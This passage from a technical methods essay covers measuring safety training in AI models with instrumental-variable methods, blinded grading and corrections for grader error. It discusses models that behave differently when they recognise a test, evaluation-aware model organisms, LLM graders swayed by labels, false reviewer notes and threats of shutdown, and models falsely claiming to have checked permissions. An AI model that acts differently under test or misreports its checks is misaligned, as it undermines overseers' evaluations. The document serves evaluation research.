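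In Feng and colleagues' data, the two instruments give different estimates. On the agent tasks, steering lowered stated recognition from 0.140 to 0.110 and refusals from 0.310 to 0.231, a ratio of 2.6. Holding 10,000 neurons fixed lowered them to 0.015 and 0.223, a ratio of 0.70. An effect on a probability can't exceed 1, so the steering ratio can't be the effect of recognition. The ratio is also very imprecise, because steering's effect on stated recognition was small and not clearly different from zero. That effect was larger on the full set of 440 unsafe requests, which includes those where the model did state recognition. There, steering lowered stated recognition from 0.092 to 0.035 and refusals from 0.594 to 0.517, so the ratio was still above 1, at 1.35. Either steering also affected refusals by another route, or it reduced recognition by much more than the drop in stated recognition.

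Agreement between instruments still wouldn't prove that the estimate is right, because nobody knows the true effect of recognition in an ordinary model. But researchers can build a model in which they know it. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) trained a model to add type hints (optional labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. The model treats any interaction with a certain fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that steering the model toward deployment reduced the type hints, and Feng and colleagues add that this worked even when the prompt still contained a sign of evaluation. The right answer is known in this case because successful steering should bring type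 hints down to their deployment rate.

This checks the steering but not the ratio, because the type hint is both the sign of recognition and the outcome. A developer could test the ratio by training a model to print a marker when it recognises a test and to refuse certain harmless requests 30 percentage points more often in those runs. A sound instrument would give a ratio of about 0.30. In a second model with the marker but no trained refusals, the ratio should be close to zero, provided the original model did not already refuse those requests more often in tests.

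*How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends also measuring the built model's trained behaviour with the trigger removed, because the model may have learned to produce it with or without the trigger. Results can also depend strongly on how researchers trained the model, as *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports for interpretability methods. The developer should therefore try an instrument on several built models trained in different ways before using it on a checkpoint where the true effect is unknown.

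## When graders can tell the environments apart

The exclusion condition can fail even if the tested model never recognises a test, because the developer analyses a grader's scores rather than the behaviour itself. The grader may be a person or a language model. If its errors depend on the environment or on the checkpoint's writing style, the score can change while the behaviour stays the same.

### Errors that are the same for both checkpoints

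A grader's sensitivity is the share of runs with an unsanctioned action that it flags. Its specificity is the share of the other runs that it passes. If p is the true rate of unsanctioned actions, then

measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)
= (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p + (1 − specificity).

If the grader makes the same errors for both checkpoints, the last term is the same before and after training, and subtracting one rate from the other removes it:

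measured effect = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true effect.

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, uses the same cancellation to compare two samples. The factor in brackets is Youden's index, which also shrank measured rule use in the earlier example. The index is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the behaviour.

Suppose training lowers the true rate of misbehavior from 20% to 10% in two environments. In one, the grader looks for deleted files, which are easy to spot. In the other, it judges whether an e-mail revealed confidential information, and it misses many leaks.

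| Environment | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rate before | Measured rate after | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 0.90 | 0.95 | 22.0% | 13.5% | −0.085 |
| E-mail | 0.60 | 0.98 | 13.6% | 7.8% | −0.058 |

Training seems to work better in the files environment, although the model improved equally in both. If rule use rose by 0.25 in each, the true effect of the rule is −0.40, but the ratios are −0.34 and −0.23. With enough runs, the J test would reject a common effect even though the effect is the same in both environments.

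With two mediators, the error can fall entirely on one of them. In the four environments A to D from the regression across environments, the true effects are −0.30 for the rule and −0.20 for recognition. If the grader excuses the model more readily in scenarios that look artificial, Youden's index could be 0.9 in A and D but 0.6 in B and C, where training raised recognition most. The measured changes would then be −0.153, −0.108, −0.084 and −0.198. The regression would give −0.30 for the rule and −0.03 for recognition, leading the developer to conclude that recognition has little effect.

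### Errors that differ between checkpoints

If the grader can tell which checkpoint it is scoring, from a label or from the writing, its errors may change with training. The false-alarm rate is 1 − specificity, and p₁ is the trained checkpoint's true rate of unsanctioned actions. The measured effect becomes

Youden's index × true effect + p₁ × change in sensitivity + (1 − p₁) × change in false-alarm rate,

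where the index is the one for the earlier checkpoint. The two added terms do not depend on the true effect, so training can appear to work when it does nothing. Suppose both checkpoints misbehave in 10% of runs, but the trained one explains its steps more carefully and the grader's false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 2%. The measured rate falls by 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027. If rule use rose by 0.25, the ratio is −0.11 for a rule that has no effect. When misbehaviour is rare, false alarms matter much more than misses. A fall of three points in sensitivity would have changed the measured rate by only 0.003.

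The error can also hide an improvement. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a safety method that, in some jailbreak tests, increased the share of replies labeled unsafe by the classifier LLaMA Guard. One explanation in the paper is that the method replaced flat refusals with replies that engage with the topic, and that LLaMA Guard flags this style even when the content is harmless. The paper also includes a reply that LLaMA Guard wrongly labeled safe.

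Errors of this sort reversed the result of a real comparison between two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but two language-model graders put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Youden's index was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's for the first grader, and 0.53 and 0.18 for the second. Two checkpoints of one model probably write more alike than Gemma and Qwen do, but safety training often changes how a model describes its own actions, and those descriptions are much of what a grader reads.

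### Blinded and unblinded assessors in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem in human graders. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, by Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, collected trials in which blinded assessors, who did not know which treatment a patient had received, and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome. In 21 trials with 4,391 patients, the odds ratios from unblinded assessors were on average 0.64 times those from blinded ones (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), which exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 36%. Most of the outcomes were subjective, such as how well a patient could function.

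Misclassifying a few patients was enough to produce this bias, as the median share misclassified was 3%. If graders of an AI model were biased to the same degree, a true fall from 20% to 10% would look like a fall from 20% to 6.6%. In any one study, though, the bias could go either way. The ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 across trials, so some unblinded assessors made the treatment look worse.

A later analysis by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues covered 66 trials with 9,451 patients and found a ratio of 0.71, an exaggeration of 29%. Comparisons between trials show smaller differences. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 1.01 for trials without blinded assessors relative to trials with them, pooling objective and subjective outcomes, and Moustgaard (2020) found no average difference between blinded and unblinded trials.

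Comparisons within trials give more convincing evidence about the effect of blinding than comparisons between trials, because trials that blind their assessors may differ from other trials in many ways. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a meta-analysis, likewise rates the within-trial evidence as moderately certain and the between-trial evidence as less certain. A developer can copy the within-trial design with little effort by having the grader score each transcript twice, once with the identifying details and once without.

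### Experiments on language-model graders

Most experiments on language-model graders use this design. The researchers keep the text fixed and change what surrounds it.

**Stated stakes.** In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models judge 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. The system prompt either mentioned no consequences or included one of three messages: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. On two safety benchmarks, each message made each grader more lenient, by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points. The largest single shift was on subtly harmful responses, where the deployment message lowered one grader's rate of unsafe verdicts from 33.1% to 23.3%. That grader wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search of 4,560 judgements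 found no mention of the consequences.

Some evaluation environments threaten the tested model with replacement or retraining, and a grader sees the threat when it reads the transcript. Gupta and colleagues put the consequences in the grader's instructions and made them depend on its verdict. A threat inside a transcript may influence the grader less than those instructions did.

An earlier verdict can sway a grader even when the grader has tools to check the evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four such graders on five sets of agent tasks. They added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the grader had got right without it. In 67–75% of these reversals by the two Claude models, the grader investigated, reached the correct conclusion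 and then deferred to the note. Even a note whose writer admitted to only skimming the run reversed about a tenth of correct verdicts.

The note's position also mattered. It had about half as much influence when the researchers inserted it into the transcript as if the tested model had written it. This matters for a checkpoint trained to check permissions, which may announce that it has verified every permission whether or not it has. Such an announcement would probably have a smaller effect than a claim of failure, because notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success on four of the five sets.

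**Authorship.** Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, gave blog posts by three models a true author label, a false one or none. The label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose sets of story elements from a fixed list, instead of writing, and then rate one another's choices. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale than those labelled "another language model". Without labels, the graders showed no overall preference for their own choices after the researchers adjusted for quality and for two graders that barely distinguished between selections.

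Label effects persist in current models and depend on the document. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four documents under six filenames, for a total of 10,944 ratings. The average shifts were mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10, but Sonnet scored one document 0.77 points higher and another 0.11 points lower under a rival model's name than under a neutral filename. Averages can hide these differences. Gemini scored documents labelled "Chen" only 0.05 points lower on average than those labelled "Sergey", but it scored one document 0.24 points higher under "Chen" and another 0.35 points lower.

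This pattern could be a problem for the interaction instrument, because a label effect that varies from document to document would probably also vary between environments, and the regression could attribute that variation to rule use. If a label changed every score by the same amount, it would add the same constant to the measured effect in every environment, and an intercept in the regression could absorb it.

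**Style.** *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested safety graders on model outputs rewritten as lists, news reports or stories. Human labels barely changed, but the story style led some graders to pass more unsafe outputs, while LLaMA Guard's false-alarm rate rose by 0.06. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), an apologetic opening changed how often graders preferred a reply. The change was more than 2% for 9 of 11 graders and more than 10% for the most sensitive. These were older graders, so the effect sizes may not carry over to newer ones. But safety training can easily make a model more apologetic, and then the grader's reaction to apologies becomes part of the measured effect.

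### What the grader needs to see

Measurement invariance means that the same behaviour gets the same score wherever it occurs. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) requires it for comparisons of a model's behaviour in test-like and ordinary contexts, "except where context is part of the property being scored". This exception covers many unsanctioned actions. For example, deleting a file is a violation only if the user hasn't allowed it, so the grader must see the permissions. The grader usually doesn't need the model's name, an earlier reviewer's comments or a line saying that the scenario is a benchmark.

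The developer should therefore start by removing everything from the transcript that the grader doesn't need for the verdict. This matters especially when a cue is the instrument for recognition. If the line "this is an evaluation" stays in the transcript, it can affect the grader as well as the model, and the developer can't tell the two effects apart. Where possible, a program should check the outcome directly, for example by comparing the files before and after the run. This keeps both the checkpoint's style and the context out of the grading.

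When context defines the behaviour, the developer can at least decide in advance how context will affect the grade. For example, a program or a first grader can list the model's actions without seeing the scenario, and a written rule can then be used to determine which of those actions the permissions allow. Järviniemi and colleagues gave their graders a specific description of the behaviour in each environment, such as suppressing a particular message, and revised the descriptions until misclassifications were rare. A narrow question leaves less to the grader's judgement, but asking a different question in each environment may also make sensitivity and specificity differ between environments, which is the problem in the files and e-mail example.

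Some cases need a rule before grading begins. If a model attacks an obviously fake target, for example, one grader may call it a violation and another may call it harmless. Without a rule, the score will depend on how realistic the environment looks, which is the feature the developer is using as an instrument.

To test for invariance, the developer can change an irrelevant detail in a fixed set of transcripts and count how many verdicts change. Some verdicts would change even without the edit, because graders are not fully consistent. *Style Over Substance* (2026) accounts for this by scoring the original replies three times and counting a shift as real only if its confidence interval lies above the rate at which the grader disagrees with itself.

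### Random order and hidden checkpoints

The next step is to mix the transcripts from all environments and both checkpoints and score them in random order, as with the runs themselves. Otherwise, a human rater who becomes stricter or more tired over time could make training appear to have an effect. A language-model grader should score each transcript in a fresh conversation. If it compares two transcripts side by side, each pair should appear in both orders, since order alone shifted preferences by between 4% and 30% for most of the graders in *Safer or Luckier?*

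The developer should also hide the checkpoint's identity by removing names, version numbers and filenames that reveal it, although its style will remain. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, a simple classifier identified which of ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance, even though the selections contained no writing by the models. The graders nevertheless showed no overall self-preference without labels, so hiding the label can help even when the source is recognisable.

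Asking graders to guess the checkpoint is a useful test, but a high success rate can be misleading. If the trained model misbehaves less, a grader can do better than chance by guessing "trained" for every well-behaved run. The developer should therefore compare guesses among runs with the same human verdict. If style still reveals the checkpoint, another model could rewrite all the transcripts in a neutral style, although it might soften or omit the action that matters.

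An evaluation report should explain how the blinding worked. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials, of which 18 relied on ratings by assessors. All 18 reported that the assessors were blinded, but five did not explain how.

### Human labels and corrected rates

Blinding reduces differences in grader error but doesn't eliminate them. To measure the differences that remain, people need to label a random sample of runs for every combination of environment and checkpoint, as with rule use. The labellers need blinded transcripts too, because the correction won't remove any bias they share with the grader.

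These labels give the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each combination. Solving the first formula of this section for p then gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language-model graders:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the e-mail environment, the measured 13.6% becomes (0.136 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ 0.58 = 0.20, and the measured 7.8% becomes 0.10. The corrected effect is −0.10, as in the files environment.

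Estimating the grader's errors once and using them for both checkpoints saves labels, but it can make the results less accurate. When Fiedler did this with the biology questions, the correction moved the estimated differences from −12.7 and −11.5 points to −33.0 and −21.8, when the true difference was +4.8. Dividing by a small Youden's index magnifies any mismatch between the models. Fiedler recommends reporting the index for each model, and the difference between them, with confidence intervals.

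Separate correction is safer but needs many labels. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give an example in which it takes about 200 labels to get a confidence interval narrower than 0.1 for a single rate, even with unlimited graded runs. The example assumes equal numbers of labelled examples with and without the behaviour. If only 10% of runs contain an unsanctioned action, people would have to label about 1,000 random runs to find 100 that do.

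With few labels, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on the human labels alone. Suppose that in the e-mail environment the grader scores 1,000 runs of each checkpoint and people label another 200 of each. The approximate standard errors for the effect of training are as follows.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's scores, uncorrected | −0.058 | 0.014 |
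| Rogan–Gladen correction | −0.10 | 0.046 |
| Human labels alone | −0.10 | 0.035 |
| PPI++ | −0.10 | 0.028 |

PPI++ is a method that starts from the human labels and uses the grader to make them more precise:

estimated rate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (grader's rate in the other runs − grader's rate in the labelled sample).

The developer chooses λ to minimise the variance. For a poor grader, λ is close to zero, so the estimate relies on the human labels instead of dividing by a small number. On the biology questions, PPI++ at least got the sign right, but it estimated the difference at 13 to 15 points, about three times the true figure. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when the grader is this poor, regardless of the estimator.

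No correction can recover behaviour that the grader never flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026), about agents that handle transactions, describes a grader that caught roughly a fifth of the defects. In one set it flagged nothing, so its results could not be corrected. By the paper's rough calculation, if such a grader flagged one case in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%.

Correcting a very low measured rate for grader error can make it negative. With a specificity of 0.968, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), this happens when the measured rate is below 3.2%, and that study sets the corrected rate to zero. This is reasonable for a single rate. In a before-and-after comparison, setting negative rates to zero would raise the trained checkpoint's average estimate and make the training look less effective, so the developer should keep the negative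 values when subtracting. The weights and the J statistic should then account for the variance of each corrected effect, including the uncertainty from the labels. Otherwise, ordinary noise in the labels could look like disagreement between environments.

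## Checking the exclusion condition and estimating when it fails

Blinded grading and direct measures of recognition can remove some violations of the exclusion condition, but a developer can't know that it has found them all. Data can refute the condition but never confirm it. To see why, write the total effect of training in environment e as

τₑ = βgₑ + dₑ,

where gₑ is again the change in rule use and β is the effect of applying the rule. The new term, dₑ, is the second-route effect, meaning the change in unsanctioned actions that training causes in that environment other than through rule use. Exclusion means that every dₑ is zero. Three environments give three equations but four unknowns, β and three second-route effects. More environments don't help, because each adds one equation and one unknown. Kang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identification and Inference with Invalid Instruments*,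 point out that β therefore has no unique solution unless researchers restrict the second-route effects in some way.

The usual restriction is that they are all zero. That leaves one unknown, so the three equations may have no common solution. The economists Masten and Poirier (2018) call such a model refutable, because some possible data would be inconsistent with it. They give the test behind the J statistic as a well-known example. But data that fit the model may fit other models just as well, including ones in which exclusion fails.

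### When every environment agrees on the wrong answer

In this invented example, applying the rule has an effect of −0.30 and recognising a test has an effect of −0.20.

| Change in rule use | Change in recognition | Change in unsanctioned actions | Ratio estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.08 | −0.40 |
| +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.16 | −0.40 |
| +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.24 | −0.40 |

Every environment gives an estimate of −0.40, so J is exactly zero, even though the developer would overstate the rule's effect by a third. Adding recognition as a second mediator doesn't help, even if the developer measures it perfectly. Recognition rises by half as much as rule use in every environment, so the matrix of first stages lacks the rank needed to separate their effects.

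The J test compares the ratios τₑ ÷ gₑ, which equal β + dₑ ÷ gₑ, so it can detect second-route effects only if dₑ ÷ gₑ differs between environments. *A note on the (in)consistency of the test of overidentifying restrictions* (2012) shows which violations the test misses even with unlimited data. Parente and Santos Silva (2012), in *A cautionary note on tests of overidentifying restrictions*, argue more broadly that such tests give little information on whether the moment conditions hold. That seems right when J is low, but a high J does show that something in the model is wrong.

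The test can also miss violations that it could detect in principle. Suppose training makes the model more hesitant, which lowers unsanctioned actions by 0.05 in every environment, and this is the only second route. The changes in the table become −0.11, −0.17 and −0.23, and the ratios run from −0.55 to −0.38. If each change has a standard error of 0.03, this violation raises the expected value of J only from 2 to about 3.2, below the 5% cutoff of 5.99.

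### Environments where the rule cannot apply

A developer can look for second routes more directly by testing both checkpoints in placebo environments, which remove any chance to apply the taught rule but keep the rest of the original environment. Training can't change rule use there, so any change in behaviour is a second-route effect. For the permissions rule, the developer could replace the step that needs permission with one that doesn't, such as writing up a failed experiment, and count falsified results as the unsanctioned action.

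van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018), in *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, call this the zero-first-stage test. In one of their examples, researchers had used being Catholic as an instrument for attending a Catholic high school in the United States. Practically nobody who attended a public school in eighth grade went on to a Catholic high school. Among these pupils, being Catholic should have made no difference to later results if exclusion held, but it was associated with three of the four outcomes. Subtracting the second-route effect reduced the estimated effect of a Catholic high school on the probability of graduating from 25 percentage points to 1.

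A placebo test that finds no significant effect is harder to interpret. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld also estimated how another child affects the working hours of Dutch mothers. Their instrument was whether the first two children were both boys, since mothers of two boys had slightly more children than mothers of a boy and a girl. The placebo group was mothers born in countries with a strong preference for sons, where having two boys did not lead to more children. The instrument had no statistically significant effect on hours in this group, but subtracting the placebo estimate still changed the estimated effect of another child on log hours from −0.235 to −0.057. Having two boys raised the number of children by only 0.065 on average, and the instrument's effect on hours is divided by that number, which multiplies any error by about 15.

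A developer faces the same problem when first stages are small. With a standard error of 0.03, the developer would usually miss a second-route effect of −0.05 in a placebo environment. In an environment where training raised rule use by 0.2, that effect would shift the estimate by −0.25. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 4,200 runs per checkpoint when the rate of unsanctioned actions is near 30%.

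The choice of placebo environment also matters. In the table above, recognition rises only where rule use rises. If that pattern continued, a placebo environment, where rule use does not rise, would show no rise in recognition and no change in behaviour, and the developer would wrongly conclude that exclusion held. A better placebo is a twin of each main environment, with the same tools, names and artificial details but no decision about permissions. If recognition rose by the same amount in each twin as in its original, and had the same effect on behaviour, the changes in the twins would be −0.02, −0.04 and −0.06. Subtracting these from the main results gives −0.06, −0.12 and −0.18, and all three ratios become −0.30, the true effect.

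This correction assumes that the second-route effect is the same in a twin as in its original. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld consider this assumption most believable when the first stage is zero by construction. For example, women can serve as a placebo group in a study that uses genetic variants as instruments for prostate cancer, because they cannot get the disease. Removing the permissions meets this standard better than selecting environments where training happened not to change rule use.

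Twins can still miss a second route that depends on the permissions themselves. For example, if a conspicuous permissions file makes the model suspect a test, removing the file also removes the suspicion. The test also can't detect an improvement by any route if the earlier checkpoint never misbehaves in the placebo environment, because the misbehavior rate is already zero.

### Curvature and outcomes that should not change

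Reardon and Raudenbush suggest plotting total effects against first stages, a check that needs no extra environments. If all nine of their assumptions hold and rule use is the only mediator, the points scatter around a straight line through the origin. With two mediators, they scatter around a plane through the origin. Curvature is evidence that first stages and mediator effects vary together, contrary to one of the method's assumptions.

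A second route can produce the same curve. Suppose the rule's effect is −0.30 everywhere, recognition has an effect of −0.20, and training raises recognition by the square of gₑ, the change in rule use. The total effect is then −0.30gₑ − 0.20gₑ². The curve would be identical if there were no second route and the rule's effect were −0.30 − 0.20gₑ, which is stronger where training changed rule use more. The developer can see from the plot that a straight line is wrong, but not which explanation is right.

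The curvature is also hard to see. For first stages of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, this curve stays within about 0.013 of the best straight line through the origin, which is less than half of a standard error of 0.03. Reardon and Raudenbush say the check needs many sites and precise estimates at each. The check can't detect the violation in the opening example, because those three points lie exactly on a straight line through the origin.

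The developer can also record outcomes that the rule should not change. Economists who study the effects of imprisonment often use the random assignment of judges as an instrument, since some judges imprison more defendants than others. *Valid Causal Inference with (Some) Invalid Instruments* (Hartford, Sridhar and colleagues, 2020) cites the objection that judges may also impose fines or give stern warnings that are missing from the data. Researchers who recorded fines could check whether the stricter judges also imposed more of them.

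For safety training, a useful outcome of this kind is how often the model completes actions that the user has clearly permitted. Suppose this falls from 90% of runs to 80%, a drop of one in nine, because the model has become more hesitant. If that hesitancy also prevents one in nine unsanctioned actions, it would lower a rate of 0.41 by about 0.046, independently of the rule. That would be 30% of the total fall of 0.15 in the first section's example.

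A change in such an outcome could also be a false alarm, because checking permissions takes steps and might leave the model too little time for permitted work. An unchanged outcome doesn't rule out recognition either, because a model that suspects a test may change only the behaviour it expects the testers to examine.

### Estimators that tolerate some invalid environments

When exclusion fails in a few environments, the developer may still be able to estimate the effect. Much of the relevant work comes from Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic variants as instruments. A variant often has several biological functions, so researchers expect some of their instruments to be invalid. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2014) showed in *Instrumental Variables Estimation With Some Invalid Instruments* that the data determine the effect if fewer than half of the instruments are invalid, even if nobody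 knows which ones.

The simplest estimator under this majority rule is the median of the separate ratios. Suppose five environments give estimates of −0.30, −0.30, −0.30, −0.45 and −0.50, and the three that agree are valid. The mean is −0.37, but the median is −0.30 and would stay there however wrong the two invalid environments were. Now suppose the estimates are −0.30, −0.30, −0.45, −0.48 and −0.50, and only the first two are valid. The median is then −0.45. The median can still be right when most environments are invalid if their errors go in both directions, but here all three invalid environments exaggerate the intervention's benefit.

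A weaker condition, the plurality rule, would handle the second list. It requires the valid instruments to form the largest group that shares a single ratio. Guo, Kang and colleagues (2016) prove in *Confidence Intervals for Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments using Two-Stage Hard Thresholding* that in a linear model this condition is necessary and sufficient for the data to determine the effect. In the second list, the two valid environments agree exactly and the other three all differ, so with unlimited data the estimate would be −0.30. If two of the invalid environments also agreed exactly, the data could not show which pair was valid.

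With noisy data, the three invalid estimates may look like one group. Guo and colleagues use a voting procedure, in which each instrument votes for the instruments whose estimates are compatible with its own. With five estimates, a version that Kang and colleagues describe in their 2024 review treats two as compatible if they differ by less than 2.58 standard errors of the difference. If each estimate in the second list has a standard error of 0.03, estimates less than about 0.11 apart are compatible. The invalid environments then get three votes each and the valid ones two, so the procedure keeps the wrong group and gives about −0.48. To separate the three invalid environments, the standard errors would have to fall to about 0.0055, which would take about 30 times as many runs.

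Hartford and colleagues propose a similar method for nonlinear effects. It finds the narrowest interval that contains a chosen number of the estimates and averages the estimates inside it. They describe the favourable case as one in which each invalid instrument is biased in a different way. But they found that invalid instruments sometimes agreed by chance, so they recommend using the method only when a majority of instruments are valid, unless there is some other reason to trust the largest group.

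Choosing instruments from the data also makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow, because they don't account for the chance of choosing wrongly. One solution in the 2024 review assumes only a minimum number of valid instruments. The developer takes every subset of that size, discards those that fail the J test, and combines the confidence intervals from the rest. This becomes impractical with many instruments, but with five environments and an assumed minimum of two valid ones, there are only ten pairs to test.

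If we assume that at least two environments in the second list are valid, the method gives two separate ranges, −0.53 to −0.42 and −0.34 to −0.26. Reporting both is more honest than choosing one group, because we cannot tell from the data which range contains the true effect. If we assume that at least three are valid, the method gives only −0.51 to −0.44, which excludes the true effect because that assumption is false.

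The review's example shows how much the assumed number of valid variants can matter. It used ten genetic variants and data on 292,757 people to estimate how body mass index affects blood pressure. Some methods estimated an effect of about 0.68 millimetres of mercury per unit of body mass index, and others about 0.40. Three methods for identifying invalid variants flagged one, two and three variants respectively, and only one variant appeared on all three lists. Combining intervals from subsets of at least six variants gave a range from −0.80 to 1.27. Another method gave a range from −0.57 to 0.69 assuming at least six variants were valid, but 0.17 to 0.65 assuming at least eight were.

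### Egger regression

Egger regression can give the right answer even if every environment is invalid. *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments* (Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess, 2015) adapted it from a test for bias in meta-analyses, where small studies may report larger effects than big ones. Here, the developer fits a line to the total effects and first stages without forcing it through the origin. *Height, body mass index, and socioeconomic status*, a study of British adults, explains that with a free intercept, the method doesn't need to assume that all the genetic variants are valid.

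In the earlier example, hesitancy lowers unsanctioned actions by 0.05 in every environment. With first stages of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the total effects are −0.11, −0.17 and −0.23. A line fitted through the origin has a slope of −0.41. If the intercept is free, the line has the correct slope of −0.30 and an intercept of −0.05, which is the effect of hesitancy.

The method also works when second-route effects vary between environments, as long as they are unrelated to the first stages. It fails if they are proportional to the first stages. In the opening example, the total effects are −0.08, −0.16 and −0.24, so the slope is −0.40 and the intercept is zero. A developer who took that zero intercept as evidence for exclusion would be wrong, as would one who relied on J.

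Allowing an intercept can make the estimate worse, as it did in environments A to D. In *Misconceptions on the use of MR-Egger regression*, Bowden (2017) accepts that the resulting estimate can be more biased than the standard estimate when the second-route effects are related to the strength of the instruments. He also rejects a proposed test for this relationship as seriously flawed.

Including an intercept also makes the slope estimate less precise. If each total effect in the three-environment example has a standard error of 0.03 and the first stages are known, the standard error of the slope rises from 0.04 to 0.11. The intercept has a standard error of 0.046, almost as large as the second-route effect. Adding one placebo environment, where the first stage is zero, would reduce the intercept's standard error to 0.025 because estimating it would no longer require extrapolating beyond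 the data.

Two practical problems from genetics also affect developers. Bowden does not recommend the current form of the method when researchers measure the cause and the outcome in the same people. A developer normally measures rule use and behaviour in the same runs, but could avoid this overlap by estimating the first stages from a random half of the runs and the total effects from the other half. Lin, Pan and Pan (2022) warn in *A practical problem with Egger regression in Mendelian randomization* that the result depends on which version of each gene counts as the baseline. Many researchers choose the baseline that makes every first stage positive, but a developer should always subtract the earlier checkpoint from the trained one, even in an environment where rule use fell. Reversing the sign there would also reverse the second-route effect, and a single intercept would no longer fit.

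Reardon, Unlu and colleagues (2016), in *Using the MSMM-IV Model to Estimate Mediator Effects*, likewise add a direct path from treatment to outcome, in a model for multisite trials. They show that the expanded model still has finite-sample bias and propose estimators meant to remove it.

### Why recognition is the hard case

These estimators suit violations that are specific to a few environments. For example, a grader may mis-score one kind of transcript, or one scenario may have ambiguous instructions. The resulting errors have different causes, so they are unlikely to match, and taking the median or a vote can limit their influence.

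Test recognition is different because the same model can recognize tests across all the environments. Most environments in a test suite share signs of being a test, especially if the same team wrote them, so the majority rule may fail. The plurality rule may also fail, because a common cause can give the invalid environments similar ratios. If training also raises recognition most in the environments where it raises rule use most, Egger regression fails too.

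Suppose that a developer uses eight environments to estimate the effect of a rule, and the true effect is −0.30. Six environments look like tests and give −0.40, and the other two are realistic enough to give −0.30. The median estimate is −0.40, and the largest group of matching estimates is also at −0.40. With enough runs, a voting procedure would classify the two realistic environments as invalid and discard them. A developer should therefore never drop an environment just because it disagrees with the rest, and should first check whether the model recognises it as a test more or less often than the others.

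Better design can help where these estimators can't. One option is the design described earlier, in which randomly assigned versions of one scenario differ only in how prominently they display the permissions. Suppose training raises rule use by 0.6 in the prominent version and 0.2 in the plain one, but raises recognition by 0.3 in both. Unsanctioned actions change by −0.24 and −0.12. The separate ratios are −0.40 and −0.60, both wrong, but the difference between the versions gives

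(−0.24 + 0.12) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2) = −0.30.

Recognition contributes −0.06 in both versions, so its contribution cancels. This is Egger regression with two points, except that the developer has deliberately changed the first stage while trying to keep the second route constant. Kang and colleagues' 2024 review describes a more general method, which uses the product of two independently assigned instruments and needs only one of them to be valid. Here the instruments are training and prominence. The comparison fails if a prominent display increases recognition more in one checkpoint than in the other, so the developer should also compare recognition in the two versions.

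### Sensitivity bounds

If a second route may remain, the developer can calculate how much it would matter. Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012), in *Plausibly Exogenous*, replace the assumption that the second-route effect is exactly zero with a range or probability distribution of plausible values. They apply their methods to questions such as the effect of retirement accounts on saving and the returns to schooling. For a single environment, rearranging the first equation of this section gives

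β = (τₑ − dₑ) ÷ gₑ.

Suppose training changes the rate of unsanctioned actions by −0.20 and raises rule use by 0.5, and the developer believes that the second-route effect lies between −0.10 and 0. If the second-route effect is 0, the rule's effect, β, is −0.20 ÷ 0.5 = −0.40. If it is −0.10, β is (−0.20 + 0.10) ÷ 0.5 = −0.20. So β lies between −0.40 and −0.20, before allowing for sampling error. If the change of −0.20 has a standard error of 0.03, extending each end by 1.96 × 0.03 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.12 gives a range of −0.52 to −0.08.

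A probability distribution gives a narrower interval but requires a stronger assumption. If the developer's uncertainty about the second-route effect follows a bell curve centred on −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.025, the estimate is −0.30 and the 95% interval runs from −0.45 to −0.15.

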